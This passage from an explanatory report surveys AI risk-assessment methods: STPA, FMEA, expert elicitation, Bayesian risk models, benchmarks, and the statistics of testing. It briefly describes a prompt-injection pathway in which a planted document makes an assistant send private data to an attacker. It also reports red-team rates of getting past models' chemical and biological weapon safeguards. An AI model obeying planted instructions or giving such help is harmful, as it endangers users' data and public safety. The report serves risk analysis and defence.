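| Wrong duration | Does not apply to signing | Help continues for weeks after the child should be working alone |

Signing takes an instant, so the analyst has to ask about duration for a different command, such as recording. If the doctor stops recording too soon, the recording misses the symptom the patient mentions at the door, and if it runs too long, it may put the next patient's illness into this patient's note.

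In the case of the draft that lists a stopped drug, the patient said that she had come off a blood thinner in March, but the model listed it as current and the doctor signed the note. The doctor may have signed for several reasons. The screen may show the finished text without the recorded words it came from. The drafts may have been right for months, so the doctor now assumes that a fluent note has been checked. Managers may have shortened appointments because the software was supposed to save time, or the developer may have changed the model last week without telling the ward. The analyst can derive requirements from these causes. The software should display the recorded sentence beside each drug, compare the draft with the existing prescriptions and make the doctor confirm every difference. The developer should announce updates in advance.

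The tutor's unsafe command has other causes. The child typed "just tell me", and the model had no information about what the child could do unaided. The teacher's feedback was misleading, since homework marks go up when the model does the homework. The app could hold back full solutions until the child has submitted an attempt. It could also set a short weekly quiz for the child to take without help and send the results to the teacher.

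An accuracy test might catch the wrong drug, but it would miss the tutor's hazard, because the solution that harms the child's learning is correct. The developer also couldn't deal with both cases by training the model to give complete answers, because the doctor needs them and the child often does not. A few entries, such as the unannounced update, belong in both analyses, and the developer could examine those once for all its customers.

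*System Safety for Health Information Technology*, a technical report listed by MIT, applies STPA to systems at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, including software that advises clinicians on decisions.

### An early analysis at OpenAI

OpenAI carried out a hazard analysis of Codex, a model that wrote computer code, before most people had used a generative model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) contained the first summary, published partly to encourage other large projects to do the same. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) set out the full method in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. Heidy Khlaaf later co-wrote the critique of AI developers' nuclear language.

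The team tested what Codex could do before analysing its hazards. Hazard analysis usually comes first because analysts know roughly what their system can do, but nobody knew this about Codex. It could handle two or three related variables in a program but struggled with four or more. It also failed to write correct code for tasks that run at the same time and share data.

The team then listed hazards from six kinds of source, ranging from the model's applications to its economic effects. It rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The team had too little data to calculate the probabilities, so it estimated them with the help of the capability tests. The combined rating determined who could accept the risk. Two of the three sample hazards in the published table, biased code and code that adds new bugs to a user's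 existing ones, were first rated 2B, which meant "stop operations and rectify immediately". After controls such as usage policies and blocked completions were considered, the team rated both 2C, which left the decision to senior management.

The remaining sample hazard was that Codex might help people build weapons or other dangerous systems that had previously required a state's resources. The team rated it 1E, acceptable with management review, because Codex could manage only narrow, tightly specified tasks. If the probability had been one level higher, senior management would have had to decide, and at two levels higher the risk would have been unacceptable. Coding models have since gone far beyond those limits, so the reason for the E rating no longer holds. Khlaaf and colleagues expected this and included continuous testing of the model's abilities in their control for the hazard.

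Their treatment of that hazard also shows how loosely such ratings can be assigned. Limiting the number of requests and the generation of helper functions moved the hazard from 1E to 3E, which is in the same decision band. These measures might well make a weapon harder to build, which would reduce the hazard's probability, but the team lowered its severity instead.

### Scoring failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method for ranking possible failures. Engineers list what each part or step should do, how and why it could fail, and what would happen if it did. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number".

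Multiplying the scores can rank a minor failure above a dangerous one. Suppose a hospital team scores a missing allergy 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 3 for difficulty of detection, which gives a product of 60. If the team scores clumsy wording 2, 8 and 4, the product is 64, so clumsy wording ranks above an error that could kill someone. Teams can avoid this by reviewing every severe failure whatever its product, but then the product no longer determines the order.

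Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 AI industry practitioners from six companies about their views of FMEA and STPA. All of them assessed or managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. In the interviews, held between June and August 2022, the interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, then discussed it with the participant for ten minutes.

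The practitioners liked having a structure. Their existing work combined brainstorming, literature searches, software tests and internal reviews, without an agreed definition of the risks they were looking for. They found that FMEA offered no systematic way to think about how people and the software affect each other. STPA appealed to many of them because it starts with the people who could lose something, but it looked harder to learn, and some wanted concrete evidence that it worked before trying it.

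Several of their doubts concerned generative models in particular. They asked how either method would work for a system with many applications or no defined one, such as a large language model. One research scientist said that the functions inside a large model have no clear boundaries, which makes the first step of FMEA difficult. Another said that for some social harms you could not tell whether the probability was 10% or 90%. If so, a likelihood score from 1 to 10 would be little more than a guess.

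The interviews are good evidence about the obstacles to adoption. Product teams earned credit for launches, and the people who found risks often had no power to make anyone fix them. The interviews provide little evidence about whether the methods find real hazards, because the practitioners had no training in safety engineering and never carried out a complete analysis.

### PHASE

Three researchers, including the interview study's lead author, then tried STPA on actual AI projects. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, turned the experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They chose three very different cases:

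| System | How the researchers learned about it | Some of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch early warning of sepsis in premature babies | A meeting with the developer and a published paper | Death or injury, doctors' time, privacy |
| Canadian software that learns to set insulin doses | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months | Death or injury, comfort and autonomy, money |
| Text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people | Creativity, diversity, quality, reputation |

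PHASE keeps the four steps, with some changes. Analysts consider social losses from the start and draw system boundaries around data collection, model building and use. A boundary around the model alone was of limited use, because developers could choose the data and the design but had little control over what the model learned. PHASE also adds a kind of cause that the researchers consider special to AI, in which retraining or wider use changes what a system does faster than people change its safeguards.

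They also found that a component's place in the diagram could change without any change to the component. The sepsis alert is advice if the doctor may ignore it, but it becomes a controller of the doctor if the hospital requires doctors to act on it. If the developer finishes the safety analysis before the hospital writes its policy, the diagram could therefore show the alert and the doctor in reversed positions.

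The image generator is the only general-purpose model of the three. The researchers decided that "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary to show whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they analysed one artist making and publishing one storyboard. In that case, the artist's prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish all offered some control. Giving the model a fixed purpose made the analysis workable, but the same generator's use for making fake news photographs would need a separate analysis.

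Rismani and colleagues argue that examining the sepsis model alone would not reveal the danger of a doctor who trusts or misreads an imperfect alert. This is plausible, though they did not test it by having a second team examine the model alone and comparing the results. One researcher did all three analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and her co-authors reviewed the analyses. The cases show that people can apply STPA to AI and get sensible results, but not how many hazards it misses.

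### Language models as analysts

STPA involves much repetitive work. A product with six controllers that each give five commands requires 120 judgements in the third step alone. Language models can produce such entries quickly, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses them for this. The model proposes the losses, hazards and controllers. Ordinary software then creates a blank entry for every command and each of the four types, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply.

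Researchers ran models from five companies on an emergency braking system, a drug infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. With the same instructions and settings, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe commands per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. A longer list may contain more real dangers or more padding, and no safety engineers scored the analyses to find out which. The blank entries also do not ensure that every controller is covered. If the model leaves the pharmacist out of the list of controllers, for example, the software creates no blanks for that role.

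The researchers then had the tool analyse itself, because it could also create hazards, such as by inventing a safety standard or failing to record which model wrote an entry. They had derived eight safeguards for such tools, including logging every request to the model and recording its exact version, and used a keyword search to check which ones the self-analysis mentioned. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together mentioned all eight, while GPT-4o and its smaller version mentioned three. The two Claude models also mentioned all eight when they analysed a separate tool for reviewing code.

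The length of the description also mattered. The weaker pair mentioned all eight safeguards when given a 490-word account of the tool, but three when given a 227-word account of the same components. An earlier trial had suggested that fuller safety instructions made the self-analysis mention more safeguards, but the effect disappeared when Tetteh and colleagues repeated the trial under fixed settings. The weaker pair mentioned six safeguards with no special instructions and three with the full instructions, and further repeats suggested that much of this difference was noise.

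Instructions did improve the tool's conduct in another experiment. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad practice, such as citing made-up standards or skipping one of the four types, and scored the responses from 0 to 2. The average was 1.03 without special instructions, 1.05 with general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with 21 rules written for STPA. The specific rules produced a large gain, but the researchers measured it against their own idea of good practice. The scores reflect how carefully the tool writes, and a carefully written analysis can still omit a hazard that later causes harm.

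A language model used to analyse a product built on a language model may overlook the situations that the product handles badly, because different models often make the same mistakes. An engineer would reduce this risk by listing the controllers before seeing the model's list.

### How much an analysis finds

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA and wrote its handbook, write that in every comparison it found all the causes found by older methods, including fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP (the plant method that looks for deviations from the intended design), as well as many others, for less time and money. The handbook leaves out most references, so a reader cannot easily check the comparisons there. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) concludes more modestly that, for AI, STPA can identify causes that unstructured threat workshops may miss.

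Independent tests of STPA outside AI have had mixed results. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA with two other methods that examine whole systems. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme) found that STPA matched a benchmark list best of four methods. However, each method had only one analyst, so STPA may have done best because its analyst was the most skilled.

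For AI systems, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, say that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which at least record each judgement so that others can challenge it. Rismani and colleagues suggest deliberately choosing several analysts who differ from one another and comparing their lists of hazards. Combining these lists would be easier than reconciling the accident frequencies from the European ammonia exercises, because a hazard that only one analyst noticed can simply be added.

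Even the joint list cannot be proved complete. The four questions cover every command in the diagram, but doctors may start asking the note-taker to suggest doses, a command the analyst did not originally include. An analyst who learns of the new use can add it, which is why STPA's developers want teams to refine the analysis as the design changes.

STPA also gives no probabilities. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to software that learns by trial and error, describes STPA as a worst-case analysis. The hospital could therefore use its table to justify checking every drug name without knowing how often the model gets one wrong. But managers could not use the table to judge whether the note-taker would injure more patients than tired doctors typing their own notes, which they need to know before deciding whether to use it.

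Getting access to the developer is often the hardest practical problem. The PHASE researchers picked their cases partly because they could work closely with the teams building the systems. Few hospitals that buy a general-purpose model can do that. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' public documents leave gaps that outsiders cannot fill, including who is responsible for some safety decisions. The hospital in the example would want to know how the developer tested the model on regional accents and similar drug names, and when the next update is due. It can test accents and drug names on its own recordings and demand notice of updates in its contract. If the developer refuses to give notice, the analyst has to record this as a hazard, and the hospital has to repeat its tests often enough to catch unannounced changes.

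## Expert estimates and quantitative risk models

A hazard analysis leaves out probabilities. When there are too few failure records to estimate them, analysts ask experts for estimates and combine these in a risk model.

### Asking experts in rounds

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and writes down an estimate, with reasons, without seeing anyone else's. An organiser then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and main arguments, and the experts revise their estimates. This repeats until the estimates settle. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study usually takes three to four months. For one assessment of five American nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

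Several AI studies use a variant, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The experts estimate alone, discuss their answers to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and then estimate alone again. They do not have to agree, because the organisers combine the final answers arithmetically.

For each quantity, an expert gives four numbers. For example, they might say that a gang's chance of writing working malware is between 20% and 50%, most likely 30%, and that they are 80% sure of the range. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and asking them to state their confidence is meant to reduce this.

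### Combining the answers

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events joined by arrows, with a probability for each event that depends on the events pointing to it. Suppose a gang tries to enter a company's network by sending a deceptive email, which works 30% of the time, and by exploiting a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If the gang's malware works 25% of the time once the gang is in, the whole attack succeeds 11% of the time.

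The arrows matter most when steps share a cause. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at any step 60% of the time, while the others succeed 10% of the time. The average chance of success at each step is 35%, and multiplying 35% by 35% gives about 12% for two steps. The right answer is 18.5%, because most gangs that pass the first step are skilled. An analyst can account for this by adding skill to the network, with an arrow to each step. The analyst can then also reason backwards from a gang's success at the first step, which raises the chance that it is skilled from 50% to 86%.

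Experts estimate each quantity as a range, and Monte Carlo simulation uses those ranges to calculate the uncertainty in the result. In each run, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges and calculates the result. It does this thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is, given the experts' beliefs. Each run uses only one expert so that a pessimist's estimates stay together. Mixing one expert's high values with another's low ones would partly cancel them out and make the spread look too small.

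### From a model's abilities to bands of risk

Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a version of probabilistic risk assessment for AI in which assessors look for hazards in what a system can do, what it knows about dangerous subjects such as biology, and what it can access, such as the internet or a company's files. They imagine each item in turn at the highest level plausible for the system, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They look for harm from both the system's successes and its mistakes.

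The assessors then trace a pathway to the harm. In one example, an assistant can add outside documents to its reference material. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant retrieves it while answering a routine question and sends private data to the attacker. Assessors can trace this pathway forwards from the assistant's ability to take in documents, or backwards from the leaked data to the steps that must have led to it.

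Each scenario is assigned a severity band and a likelihood band. The six severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for other harms such as financial and job losses. Most of the nine likelihood bands span a factor of ten. A grid converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The broad bands avoid implying more precision than the evidence supports.

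When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons, much as in a Delphi study, and keep the highest estimate that someone can justify. The final report card also shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, so that mild scenarios do not dilute a severe one. Both rules are sensible for deciding what to investigate, but they push the results upwards, so a regulator should not read the report card as a best estimate.

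### A one-in-10,000 estimate

Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula for the likelihood of a harmful scenario:

chance of harm = chance the capability exists × chance someone misuses it if it exists × chance that harm follows misuse

Suppose the assessors put these at 0.5, 0.02 and 0.01 for the coming year. Multiplying them gives 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which lies on the border between two likelihood bands.

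If each of the two small factors could be ten times too high or too low, the chance of misuse ranges from 0.002 to 0.2, and the chance that harm follows ranges from 0.001 to 0.1. The overall estimate then ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, which covers four of the nine likelihood bands. If the harm were a thousand deaths, the expected toll would range from one death in a thousand years to ten deaths a year.

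The extremes require both factors to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the assessors are 90% sure of each tenfold range, their errors are unrelated, and their beliefs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A simulation would then give a 90% range of about 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 390. The average of the simulated answers would be about 7 in 10,000, because high values raise an average more than low values reduce it. Multiplying the number of deaths by the central figure of 1 in 10,000 would therefore understate the expected number of deaths about sevenfold.

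### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Developers measure their models' capabilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Touzet and colleagues point out that a benchmark score is an input to a risk model and does not by itself show how much harm will occur. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, tried to convert benchmark scores into risk estimates for one step of a cyberattack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware successfully with a model's help.

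The measure of the model's ability was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The experts saw five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and had to assume for each that it was the hardest the model could solve. Professional forecasters had already put the group's chance without a model at 25%. The experts' average estimate was between 30% and 35% with the models of early 2025, and between 40% and 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

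This was a small pilot. The experts had 15 minutes for each puzzle in a two-hour online workshop, and only seven answered every question. The organisers excluded answers from two experts who had misread the question, and the rest still disagreed widely. The estimates also cover only one step in an attack, because they assumed that the group had already got into the company's systems and had full access to the model's abilities.

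Luca Righetti, partly with John Halstead, made similar conditional estimates for severe risks such as biological attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The forecasters suppose a test result, for example that AI enables an extra 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. They then estimate how much this would raise the chance of an outcome such as an epidemic started by a lone terrorist.

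The lack of recent biological attacks puts only a loose upper limit on such estimates. Thirty years without an attack would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 10% a year. An estimate that AI had doubled a much smaller risk would be compatible with the same record.

### SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios

In December 2025, SaferAI extended its pilot from a single step to whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The work had six steps:

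1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, how often each one tries in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who get no real help from AI, using crime data, past cases and an expert's review.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much a model could help.
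5. Estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates in a Bayesian network and use Monte Carlo simulation to get a range for the expected yearly loss in dollars.

The nine scenarios ranged from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Others included data theft, sabotage of infrastructure and ransomware, in which attackers demand payment to unlock a victim's files or keep them private. The benchmarks were Cybench and BountyBench, which tests whether models can find, exploit or repair real software flaws.

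SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine joined its Delphi panel. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. It required 50 estimates from each expert, for ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, along with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, which answered in the roles of five invented cybersecurity specialists. A human expert checked all of the model's answers for implausible values.

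With the best AI of October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. It rose further with AI that could solve every benchmark task. Different quantities drove the increase in different scenarios. The simulated losses also varied widely. In the small-firm scenario, the average loss based on the human panel's estimates was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated losses, because a few extreme outcomes raised the average. The spread generally widened as the assumed AI became more capable.

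In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, better AI appeared to reduce the risk. The stand-ins had reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But they had also given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI, and this alone can lower an average. For open-ended quantities such as damage, the team calculated the average as

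(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the damage from an attack ranges from $1 million to $30 million, with a best guess of $2 million and an average of $6.5 million. If a substitute estimate has the same best guess but lowers the top of the range to $4 million, the average falls to about $2.2 million, which reduces the expected loss by two-thirds.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but think the results can help with direction and priorities. The two falling scenarios are a reason to doubt even the direction where no human panel took part. The phishing result has a different weakness, because phishing depends on deceiving people and neither benchmark tests that.

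### Language models as stand-in experts

Both the human panel and the stand-ins assessed the small-firm scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the stand-ins' estimates of open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts by each and the damage were all 70% lower, the expected loss would be 37 times lower, because these quantities are multiplied together. In the study, the two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

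Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. One human expert gave a figure one third of the value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The stand-ins sometimes estimated that a model able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, although the instructions said it could solve the easier tasks too.

Lorenz and Fritz tested panels of language-model stand-ins for experts on quantities with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. Across three benchmarks, the panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other agents' scores missed by 12 to 20 points. The panels' predictions had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the actual scores. On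 two of the benchmarks, the predictions became useless when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, so the panels were clearly using what they already knew about the agents and the benchmark.

The stand-ins were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than all the others, which is the situation forecasters of future AI risk face. Predicting a test score from similar test scores is also much easier than predicting how many criminals will adopt a new tool.

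The researchers also repeated three studies that had used human panels: SaferAI's malware pilot, its small-firm ransomware scenario and an assessment of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The stand-ins agreed with the human experts on most quantities. They differed most on open-ended counts and forecasts for the distant future, where the human experts were also least certain. One gap in the ransomware study came from an ambiguous question, and the estimates became consistent after the researchers reworded it. Some of the disagreement between people and stand-ins may therefore come from how the questions were worded. Mario Fritz co-wrote both this study and SaferAI's cyber study, so the check was not fully independent.

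*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary computer security. Five models and a group of people rated the risk in 18 scenarios. The models' ratings rose and fell with the human ratings but were lower and less varied. Models standing in for experts therefore look more useful for ranking risks than for estimating their size. Adding more models may not help much, since different models often make the same mistakes. An organisation that can afford only a few human experts would do better to ask them about the number of attackers and the amount of damage, where the models diverge most.

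### Linked steps and missing routes

Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. The resulting error grows with the number of steps. If the skilled and unskilled gangs in the earlier example attempt a ten-step attack, multiplying the average chance of 35% ten times gives about 1 in 36,000. The correct figure is about 1 in 330, because nearly all the gangs that finish are skilled.

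SaferAI reduces this error by asking for the chance of passing each step given success at the previous one. In the ten-step example, that would give about 1 in 890, which is still too low by a factor of 2.7 because a gang that has passed nine steps is almost certainly skilled, and success at the ninth step alone is not enough to show that. The example probably exaggerates the error for SaferAI's scenarios, since each one fixes the attacker's general level of skill. But the model does not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, and an easier crime would presumably attract more criminals.

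A full Bayesian network could include more of these links, but it would need many more estimates. An event with ten yes-or-no causes can require 1,024 probabilities, and each additional cause doubles the number. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is. Their co-authors include Malcolm Murray, who led SaferAI's studies, and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, so this finding does not come only from opponents of the approach.

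The models also leave out some routes to harm. SaferAI's classifications allowed 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, and the team favoured those with historical precedent, so a new kind of attack would be absent. Analysts often add a small probability for causes they have not listed, but SaferAI set this probability to zero for simplicity, which treats every unlisted route as impossible. Its ranges also describe uncertainty about average losses and may miss rare disasters.

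Other omissions bias the estimates upward. The cyber study assumes that attackers can get past a model's safeguards and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. As with the first reactor study, nobody can say whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

### Updating a guess

Risk estimates for AI go out of date quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved about 20% of the tasks in the Cybench benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 60% later that year. Data on crime without AI also go out of date. Ransom payments, for example, can change sharply from one year to the next. SaferAI tried to make its estimates last by tying them to task difficulty, so that an analyst can test a new model and look up the corresponding risk. Once models solve nearly every task, however, analysts can no longer use the benchmark to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger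 one, and experts have to make new estimates based on harder tasks.

Estimates are easier to update with stand-ins for human experts than with a human panel, which can't be reconvened for every new measurement. Lorenz and Fritz gave their stand-ins ice-sheet observations that had appeared after the original sea-level study, and the stand-ins refined their estimates.

Murray and colleagues argue that explicit numbers are better than words partly because people can find and correct mistakes in them. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply losses tenfold and recorded losses barely change, the modelers have to re-examine their assumptions. A prediction that losses will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. The team also tested whether review catches errors by changing three of the twelve probabilities in a set before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.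 The test involved only one expert and three errors, but it shows that he was not simply approving what he received.

The argument is convincing for common crimes. A tenfold rise in ransomware losses would be easy to notice, though a 30% rise could be hidden by normal variation and unreported attacks. The argument is much weaker for rare disasters. Suppose the two ends of the earlier example, a yearly chance of harm of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in a million, seem equally credible at first. It would take 69 years without harm for the lower estimate to become twice as credible as the higher one.

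Analysts can check the separate factors sooner, but the easiest one to check affects the estimate least in that example. If tests proved the capability existed, the first factor would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the estimate would only double, to 1 in 5,000. The probability of misuse and the probability that harm follows would each still have a hundredfold range. Better evidence about how people use models, and what happens afterwards, would narrow the estimate far more than another benchmark score.

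## Tests of models and trials with people

Before a developer releases a model, researchers can use three designs to measure some of the quantities that experts would otherwise have to guess. A capability benchmark gives the model a standard set of tasks. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or programs try to get past the model's safeguards. In a controlled trial, some people do a job with the model's help and others do it without. Each design leaves different steps between its result and actual harm untested.

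| Design | What it measures | What else harm would require |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmark | Whether the model can do a set task | Someone gets the model to help, understands the answer and carries it out |
| Adversarial testing | How often attackers get help that the safeguards should block | The help is correct, and someone can use it |
| Controlled trial | How much better people do with the model (uplift) | Someone intends harm and completes the steps that the trial left out |

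### Exam scores in biology

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about laboratory work with viruses, such as how to fix an experiment that has gone wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model in the original study answered 43.8% correctly, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

Low scores on such tests used to be reassuring, because a model that knew less than a specialist seemed unlikely to turn a novice into one. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that this argument no longer works, since models now outscore experts on most biology benchmarks. But a high score does not show that a model is dangerous. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a new model's results on the text questions from the virology test, notes that the test does not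 measure whether the model would agree to give harmful help, whether anyone could do the work in a laboratory, or how much the help would improve a user's results.

Small differences between scores mean little. On a related set of 100 questions, the Beam report gives the top model 60.7% and three others 60% each, but the margin of error for a set that size is about ten percentage points either way.

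The form of the questions can affect scores more than the choice of model. Bengio and colleagues note that models can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions, which inflates their scores. *LABBench2* (2026), a revised benchmark for biology research, requires models to write their answers and find information in documents and files. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original version, depending on the model. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that test format can also make health chatbots look worse than they are at judging how urgently someone needs care.

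Some newer benchmarks come closer to real work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives models tasks that combine biology with programming, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. One model also wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. The researchers excluded tasks that a model refused, so the scores measure how well a model does the tasks it attempts.

Even a low success rate can be worrying when attempts are cheap. A model that solves a hacking task in one run out of twenty, at $3 a run, costs $60 per success on average. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by the AI security company Irregular, recommends measuring this expected cost when the likely attackers are criminals who have little money, attack many targets and do not need every attack to work. A state agency attacking one well-defended target would face different obstacles.

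None of these scores is a probability of harm. SaferAI's conversion of hacking scores into probabilities relied on expert judgement for that reason.

### What a clean record can prove

The 3/*n* limit on the failure rate after *n* clean trials comes from a short calculation. If a model fails each trial with probability *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the 95% limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

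(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a hospital tests a note-taking model on 3,000 representative recordings and finds no wrong drug in the notes, it can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below 1 in 1,000. A single wrong drug would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

This is good enough for many ordinary failures, especially if a doctor checks the notes. It does not work for very rare ones, as software engineers established long before language models. Engineers of life-critical systems have traditionally required a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that such requirements were often near or beyond the limit of the state of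 the art, and that makers of the most critical software did not usually demonstrate rigorously that they had met them. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours had directly prompted the 1993 paper.

By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a program meets that requirement would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. This is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand. Analysts who model the program's internal structure still need more tests than they can run. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

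A clean record is also a weak guide to much heavier use. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before testing, the chance that the next *m* uses will all go well after *n* clean tests is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 10,000 clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is therefore about 50% in the next 10,000 uses and 99% in the next million. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* also notes that evaluations cover thousands of examples while deployment covers far more. These figures are based on the pessimistic starting assumption that all failure rates are equally likely. Experience with similar models could justify a more optimistic one, but the added confidence would come from that experience and not from the 10,000 tests.

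All this arithmetic assumes that the tests are a fair sample of use. Benchmark questions are not, because their designers choose them to be hard or to cover a subject. Red-teamers deliberately look for inputs that make the model fail. An error rate from either kind of test therefore cannot be used as the error rate among ordinary users. A hospital would need to sample its own recordings to estimate that rate.

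### Breaking through safeguards

The company Gray Swan attacks new models with known methods and publishes how often their safeguards fail. The table shows results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for three models released in November 2026. A "break" means that the model helped the attacker with a chemical or biological weapon when it should have refused. The columns for fifty attempts use the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

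| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, fifty attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |

On these assumptions, a safeguard that stops 94% of attempts would fail against almost anyone willing to spend an afternoon trying to get past it. Repeated attempts also narrow the relative gaps between models. For chemical weapons, Neon's rate is four times Astra's on one attempt but less than twice Astra's over fifty.

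Neither assumption holds for real attackers. Their success rates differ, for example. If a tenth of attackers succeed on 57% of attempts and the others never do, the average is still 5.7% per attempt. But after fifty attempts each, only about 10% of the attackers have succeeded, rather than the 95% expected under the two assumptions.

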